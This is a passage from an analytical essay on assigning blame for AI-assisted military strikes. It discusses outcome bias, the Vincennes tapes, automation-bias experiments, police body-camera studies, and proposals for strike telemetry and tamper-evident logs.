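The commanders at Minab have a weaker case for saying that the risk was clear only in hindsight. Suppose, using invented figures, that 300 of the first day's 1,000 targets carried a warning about old intelligence, and that each of the 300 had a 1-in-300 chance of being a school. An officer who looked at one warning would have had little reason to expect a school. But if a commander overrode all 300, the chance that at least one target was a school would be 1 − (299/300)³⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An investigator could excuse the officer and still fault the commander for a risk that was plain beforehand.

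Outcomes also affect which decisions receive scrutiny. If the Minab compound had still been a barracks, the old record and hurried approval would probably have drawn no inquiry. O'Connor quotes Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, who thinks the main issue is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Checking a random sample of successful strikes would show whether Minab's errors were unusual. It would also let investigators judge some decisions without being influenced by a terrible outcome.

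### Scapegoats, excused operators or "process"?

If operators were scapegoats, as the moral crumple zone suggests, the people nearest the weapon would be penalized while commanders and makers escaped. Uruzgan comes closest, since McHale criticized the Predator crew most harshly. But he also faulted their superiors, and McChrystal penalized officers in Afghanistan. The Patriot cases are almost the reverse. The crews approved or prepared the shots, but the published reports attributed most of the fault to the system and to how the Army had trained them to use it.

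The volunteers in the hospital experiments held a nurse responsible whenever she had formal power to stop the machine. Official investigators seem more forgiving of operators. They know more about time pressure and faulty equipment than a volunteer who reads a short story, but they also belong to the organisation that would have to admit a failure. No one was punished for the Kabul strike, although it killed seven children, which suggests that outcome bias, if present, did not outweigh these influences.

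Four well-known cases can't show what armed forces usually do. After an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people, though none faced criminal charges. Reprimands can also remain private, and an officer may lose a promotion without a public explanation.

The Kabul strike is the clearest example of an investigation blaming the process instead of a person. This finding can be accurate, because a series of small, understandable errors may kill people even if nobody is negligent. But people design processes, staff them and decide when to rush them. Investigators who excuse an analyst because the procedure was poor should also ask who was responsible for the procedure. If they don't, the case looks like a responsibility gap even though nobody has shown that the people in charge lacked control or foresight.

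An investigation of the Minab strike could likewise stop at "over-reliance on AI." The phrase seems to blame the users, and Pentagon officials stress that human commanders decide whether to strike. But the Defense Science Board traced the Patriot crews' trust in their machine to the Army's training. Torpey reports that it is unclear why some Central Command staff expected Maven to catch outdated records. If their superiors or Palantir led them to expect this, much of the blame for relying on the software belongs to whoever did so, but the staff deserve more of it if they simply assumed it.

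## Does a machine's record of a strike improve accountability?

To decide whether staff trusted Maven too much before the Minab strike, investigators need to know what the software showed the staff and what the staff did next. Targeting systems can automatically record much of this as *telemetry*, a time-stamped record of sensor data, machine outputs and operator inputs.

People who want armed forces to keep machine records of strikes hope the records will correct faulty memories, and the evidence for this is good. They also hope the records will make operators more careful, for which the evidence is mixed, and help others blame the right people, for which it is discouraging.

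### What a targeting system can record

A full record of a strike could include:

- Sensor data, such as drone video or radar tracks.
- Machine outputs, meaning every detection, label and recommendation, with the confidence score the model gave it.
- The display, meaning what each operator's screen showed at each moment, including any warnings.
- Operator inputs, such as clicks, trigger pulls and changes to settings.
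- The time of every entry.
- The version of the model, its settings and the databases it drew on.

*Assessing Algorithmic Influence* recommends logging changes and incidents as well as normal operation, and warns that results may be impossible to reproduce unless someone tracks software versions. Suppose a company improves its model a week after a strike. An investigator who runs the old video through the new model might see a correct label and wrongly conclude that the analyst ignored it.

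Confidence scores are easy to misread. A score of 0.81 means an 81 per cent chance of being right only if tests have shown that about 81 per cent of labels with that score are correct. If the model is overconfident, only 60 per cent of those labels might be correct.

### Seven seconds in an invented log

This log covers the imagined strike on the water tanker.

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
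| 14:02:10 | Vision model, version 4.3 | Labels the truck "missile launcher", confidence 0.81 |
| 14:02:10 | Analyst's screen | Shows the footage, box and label, but no score |
| 14:02:16 | Analyst | Accepts the label |
| 14:02:43 | Ranking software | Recommends a strike by the nearest armed drone |
| 14:02:43 | Officer's screen | Shows the label, a map and the ranked aircraft, but no footage or score |
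| 14:02:50 | Officer | Approves the strike |

The log shows that the model made the first mistake, the analyst accepted it, and the officer approved the recommendation seven seconds after it appeared. If the officer later recalls studying the truck on her own screen, the log shows that she is mistaken. It would also disprove an accusation from her commander that she ignored a doubtful score, because her screen never showed one.

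Even the recorded times need checking, because they may come from different clocks. Suppose the ranking software runs on a server, but the officer's own computer timestamps her click and its clock is three seconds slow. A click logged at 14:02:50 then happened at 14:02:53, and she had ten seconds instead of seven.

We also don't know what she did in those seconds. She may have been watching the truck on a colleague's monitor for ten minutes, or looked away until the last moment. The log shows that the words "missile launcher" were on her screen, but not whether she took them for a computer's guess or for a finding that the analyst had checked. An eye tracker could record where she looked, but it would not settle how she understood the words.

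The log also can't show whether she could realistically have refused, because it records her click but not the pressure she was under. Her screen may have had a "reject" button, but her commander may have wanted the list finished by noon or made officers justify every rejection in writing. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a commentary, argues that lack of time, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational to rely on a machine. People stop questioning its output when a challenge is more trouble than it seems to be worth.

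An investigator can learn more from many logs than from one. If the officer approved 199 of her last 200 recommendations in about seven seconds each, she may have been approving them by reflex, or the recommendations may have been excellent. But if everyone in the cell took about 40 seconds per recommendation before the commander ordered them to work faster, and about seven seconds afterwards, the logs are evidence about the commander as well as the officer.

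### Correcting memory: the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its radar and computer data on magnetic tape. Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the inquiry, compared the tapes with the crew's testimony in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988).

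| | What crew members reported or recalled | What the tapes showed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude around the time of firing | About 7,800 feet and falling | Nearly 13,000 feet and rising |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| Identification signal | A military code that the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only a code of a type that any aircraft can send |

Several people in the ship's operations room remembered the aircraft descending. One said he had not been able to get the figure of 7,800 feet out of his mind. The ship's own report that day also put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending. Fogarty traced one supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet to a real reading, taken 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the wrecked airliner was falling towards the sea.

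Without the tapes, investigators would have had several Vincennes witnesses and a same-day report that agreed with one another. The crew of a nearby frigate, the Sides, remembered the aircraft climbing, but they had no tapes of their own. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that the Vincennes witnesses might not have reached their belief independently, which made their agreement weaker evidence than it looked.

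The tapes also helped explain the military code. An operator had selected the airliner as it took off from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The device that read identification signals did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he left it pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that the device could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

The inquiry also weakens Kahn and colleagues' use of the case as an example of algorithm aversion. Aegis held accurate data on the airliner's climb and signal, but Crowe stressed that it could not identify types of aircraft. An operator had classed the airliner as "unknown, assumed enemy". The crew therefore had data that should have raised doubts, but they did not overrule a correct identification by the machine, because it had not made one.

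The most important gap in the record was what the captain and two other senior officers had done at their consoles, which investigators could not determine because they could not extract data from the display system. One of the two, the air defence officer, had passed the captain reports that the aircraft was descending. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that a quick look at the readout in front of that officer would have shown the aircraft climbing. The officer testified that he had trusted colleagues he knew to be reliable. The tapes held the correct altitude, but the large screens the senior officers used could not display altitude as it changed.

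The tapes also did not show why someone had reported a descent. Two medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort the evidence to fit the attack they expect. Fogarty also thought that a crewman might have called out the aircraft's distance and others had heard it as altitude, or that the crewman might have misread his display.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers another explanation. The computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to a distant American jet. When the captain asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Fogarty's timeline gives this some support. About two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly called up 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. But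 Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between the ships.

Investigators with thousands of exact readings could still support either of two explanations. One is that stress distorted what the crew saw, in which case the remedy is better training and selection. The other is that the computer reused a number that people were still using, in which case much of the fault lies in its design.

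### Does expecting to answer for a decision improve it?

A record might help before anything goes wrong, if operators check the machine more carefully because they expect to explain themselves. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, shows how much that checking could improve. She had 80 students monitor gauges and a map on simulated flights. Half had an automated aid that told them when to act, but it failed to flag six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

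These were errors of omission, which the experiments on advice about killing could hardly measure. Errors of commission were common too. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. But students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (89, against 84 for students without it), so removing it would not have improved their overall performance.

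In another experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The benefit probably depends on what people have to answer for. A commander who used telemetry mainly to find slow operators would give them a reason to check less.

Results with professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. Making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable performed better, whichever group they were in. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* likewise reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

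Those comparisons can't show that feeling accountable made anyone more careful, because a conscientious pilot is likely both to feel accountable and to check. But they do suggest why the experimenters' instruction had no detectable effect on the pilots. People whose job already makes them answerable for lives may gain little from another reminder. A targeting officer is probably more like a pilot than a student.

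*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes the task closest to targeting. In a simulated combat search, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. The result favours accountability if the difference disappeared because accountable students did better with the less reliable aid, but not if it disappeared because they did worse with the more reliable one.

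The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that, across the wider research, the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, is more doubtful about accountability because much of the older work studied people dealing with other people, and it is unclear how far its findings apply to people working with today's automation.

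Accountability in these experiments also differs from automatic logging because it means expecting to explain a decision to someone. An operator who knows only that a computer is storing her clicks may soon forget about the log if nobody ever opens it.

### What police body cameras suggest

Police body cameras are the closest field test. Officers who wear them may use force, and they know that the camera is recording and that a superior or a court may watch the footage. Supporters expected the cameras to deter misconduct.

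*Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies, most of them American. Officers with cameras used force 6.8 per cent less than officers without them, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 19.5 per cent to a rise of 7.9 per cent, so the cameras may have had no effect on force or even increased it. Complaints from the public fell by 16.6 per cent, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 30.0 per cent. Lum and colleagues say it is unclear whether officers behaved better or people complained less about the same behaviour.

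A later analysis by Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, is similarly inconclusive. It covered 18 American studies of police reforms, ten of which tested cameras. Police use of force fell by 11 per cent on average and complaints by 18 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. These averages combine cameras with training courses and other reforms, so they can't show the effect of cameras alone.

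Results vary widely between individual trials of body-worn cameras. *What evidence supports the use of Body Worn Cameras in mental health* lists one trial in which use of force fell by 61.4 per cent and another with no significant change. In Washington, D.C., David Yokum and colleagues randomly assigned cameras among more than 2,000 officers and detected no effect on use of force or complaints. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, a US Justice Department guide to what works, rates an Australian programme as having "Negative Effects" for both outcomes.

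Officers' freedom to switch the camera off may explain part of the variation. Tentative evidence from Lum and colleagues' analysis suggests that cameras may reduce force more when departments tightly restrict that freedom. Cain (2026), in *Do body cameras change police behaviour?*, reports that police in New South Wales promised in June to make recording mandatory whenever officers use force or another police power. Telemetry has an advantage here because software can log every decision, whether or not the operator chooses to record it.

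Telemetry compares less well with police cameras in other ways. A camera can deter an officer who knows that a punch would be hard to justify. The targeting officer in the tanker strike believed the label, so she had no bad intention to deter. She needed to look more carefully, which makes the automation experiments a better guide to her case than the police trials. Drone crews already work under video recording, and the crews at Uruzgan and Kabul still made mistakes. A log of the software's outputs would add to surveillance that operators are used to.

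None of these researchers studied telemetry from AI-guided strikes, so any claim about its effect on operators' conduct is a guess based on studies of students, pilots and police. Lum and colleagues also found that research on police cameras had not examined whether the cameras strengthen accountability, as opposed to changing how often officers use force or attract complaints.

### From an accurate record to fair blame

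The Vincennes tapes ended the dispute over the airliner's altitude, but senior officers who accepted them still disagreed about blame. Fogarty recommended no discipline. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal and issued the air-defence officer a letter of censure for failing to check it.

Crowe doubted that the report had determined the captain's decision to fire. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, he pointed out that it came after the captain had permission to fire, and only 20 to 30 seconds before he fired. The defence secretary had the letter withdrawn on Crowe's advice. The timings could show when the captain heard the report, but not whether he would have held fire without it.

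The tapes cleared Aegis, and when parts of the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators. Fogarty called the system's performance excellent and wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Yet he also recommended considering design changes so that the large screens could show altitude and the signal reader would follow a selected aircraft. A log of correct readings makes it easy to defend a machine, even when its display did not show those readings clearly.

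In the second experiment in *In the loop, out of sync*, people blamed a hospital's technical staff and board more when they knew its AI was badly designed. The badly designed systems failed a standard called "track and trace". The "trace" part requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities, limits and likely effects.

The effect was modest, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings of the technical staff and 3 per cent for the board. The researchers did not test the two parts of the standard separately, so the result can't show what traceability does alone. Tracing in this sense also requires a person who understands the system, and no amount of stored data can replace that person. A log could help by recording who approved the model for use.

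Telemetry may concentrate blame on the operator. It records the time of the operator's click to the second, but not the manager's decision to shorten the tests or the general's decision to cut the staff who would have checked the target. Investigators who rely on it will find the operator's part the easiest to describe. They would need purchase records, test results and staffing decisions to describe the others' parts equally well.

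### How the picture changes the verdict

The way a camera presents an act affects what viewers conclude about it, even though video seems to let them judge for themselves. In the 1980s the psychologist G. Daniel Lassiter began to study recorded police confessions. He found that viewers judged a confession more voluntary when the camera pointed at the suspect than when it also showed the interrogator.

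Broderick Turner, Eugene Caruso and colleagues found a related effect in police video in 2019. In eight experiments, 2,119 people watched an incident filmed by either an officer's body camera or a dashboard camera. They judged the officer's actions less intentional in the body-camera version, partly because the person wearing a camera hardly appears in its picture.

Drone video shows the target and never the officer who approved the strike. If the same effect holds, viewers may see her choice as less deliberate than they would if a camera had filmed her at her desk. This is an extrapolation, because the police in the studied videos were at the scene and she was not.

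Playback speed also affects how people judge a recording. In 2016 Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse showed people real footage of a killing during a robbery, or of violent collisions in American football. Viewers who saw slow motion judged the act more intentional than those who saw it at normal speed. They felt the person had had more time to act, even when they knew how many seconds had passed. Showing viewers both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it.

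An investigator who reads a log line by line does something similar. After spending an hour on the seven seconds between the recommendation and the approval, the investigator may think the officer had ample time to decide. The investigator could also replay the officer's screen at normal speed, including the messages and waiting targets that competed for her attention. If the experiments are a guide, this would make the judgment less biased but not neutral.

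### The civilian-casualty files

In the air war in Iraq and Syria, the American military had many records and examined them itself. In December 2021 *The New York Times* published an investigation by Azmat Khan, based on more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties between 2014 and 2018. The newspaper had obtained the assessments through freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits.

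None of the files it received contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action. Investigators had visited the site of a strike in only one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two. They relied heavily on the military's own video and strike records, and poor or brief footage often limited what they could learn. A camera above a house can't show a family inside it. If officials treat such footage as proof that no civilians were present, they clear the people who made the mistake by relying on the same incomplete view that led to it.

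In one case the military reported killing 85 Islamic State fighters near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar in 2016. Khan reported that the bombs had hit houses where families were sheltering, and that more than 120 villagers had died. She could test the official account because she went to strike sites and talked to survivors.

The files are strong evidence that keeping records does not by itself lead an armed force to hold people accountable. They became much more useful once an outsider could compare them with evidence from the ground. Some of these deaths may have followed honest and reasonable mistakes, so the lack of punishment does not prove that anyone escaped punishment they deserved. AI also did not recommend the targets in the way Maven now can.

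### An "ethical black box"

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store what the machine sensed and the relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out why it acted as it did. Winfield and others later drafted an open standard for such recorders in social robots.

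A weapon would need a broader version of such a recorder. A recorder inside a drone could show what its camera filmed and which target the drone locked onto, but the officer's screen and the database behind the recommendation may be on other continents. Investigators would have to match records from several companies' devices and correct for differences between their clocks at every step. Armed forces also have a reason to store as little as possible on board, because an enemy could capture the equipment.

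The comparison with aviation is also imperfect because international rules make preventing future accidents, not apportioning blame, the aim of air accident investigations, and restrict other uses of cockpit voice recordings. This is partly why pilots can accept constant recording. If an armed force used a machine's record of strikes to discipline operators, it might get fairer trials but lose some of the candour that makes after-action reviews useful.

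### What official rules require

Governments have endorsed traceability mostly in general terms. In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted "traceable" as one of its five principles for AI. This principle requires relevant staff to understand the technology and requires its methods, data sources and design documents to be open to audit. NATO's 2021 principles pair traceability with explainability. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that asks states to make methods, data sources and documentation auditable by their own defence personnel.

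*Responsible by Design* (2025), by GC REAIM, an international commission that the Dutch government set up, argues that developers should build in ethical and legal compliance from the earliest stage. That is sensible for telemetry, since nobody can recover a screen display that the system never saved.

The American principle, the NATO principles and the 2023 declaration mainly cover how people develop and understand AI. They do not specify what a targeting system must record for each strike, how long an armed force must keep the record, or who outside that force may see it. An armed force could document a model's training data thoroughly and still be unable to show what an officer's screen displayed at a particular second.

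Civilian law is more specific. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and will require the organisations using them to keep the logs for at least six months. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A European bank may therefore have a clearer legal duty to log an AI's part in refusing a loan than an army has to log an AI's part in a strike.

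### Who holds, edits and classifies the record

The armed force that carried out a strike normally holds the record and decides how much of it to classify. It often has good reason to classify telemetry, which can reveal a sensor's range or how to fool a model. But it can also use classification to withhold evidence of its own mistakes. The public version of Fogarty's report has names and whole passages blanked out, and the Pentagon released video of the 2021 Kabul strike only after *The New York Times* sued. Companies that run targeting software may also hold logs, and they have their own reasons to protect them.

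An outsider who obtains a record can also shape what people see. In 2007 an American helicopter crew in Baghdad killed two Reuters employees and several other people. Reuters requested the helicopter's video under freedom-of-information law but did not get it. In 2010 WikiLeaks published a full version of about 39 minutes and an edited one of about 17 minutes titled *Collateral Murder*. Viewers of the edited version saw the killings described as murder before they saw any footage.

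A strike log can be kept secret and still be protected against tampering. When a strike ends, a computer can turn the whole log into a short code called a hash, and send only the code to a court or an inspector. The code reveals nothing useful about the strike. If someone later changes even one entry, the log will produce a different code, and the inspector will know. Inspectors with security clearance could then examine the log without publishing it.

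A hash proves only that nobody has changed the log since the hash was computed. It can't show that the clocks were right or that the system recorded everything that mattered. The navy documented the chain of custody for the Vincennes tapes, and its analysts called the data excellent, but the tapes didn't record what the captain had done at his console.
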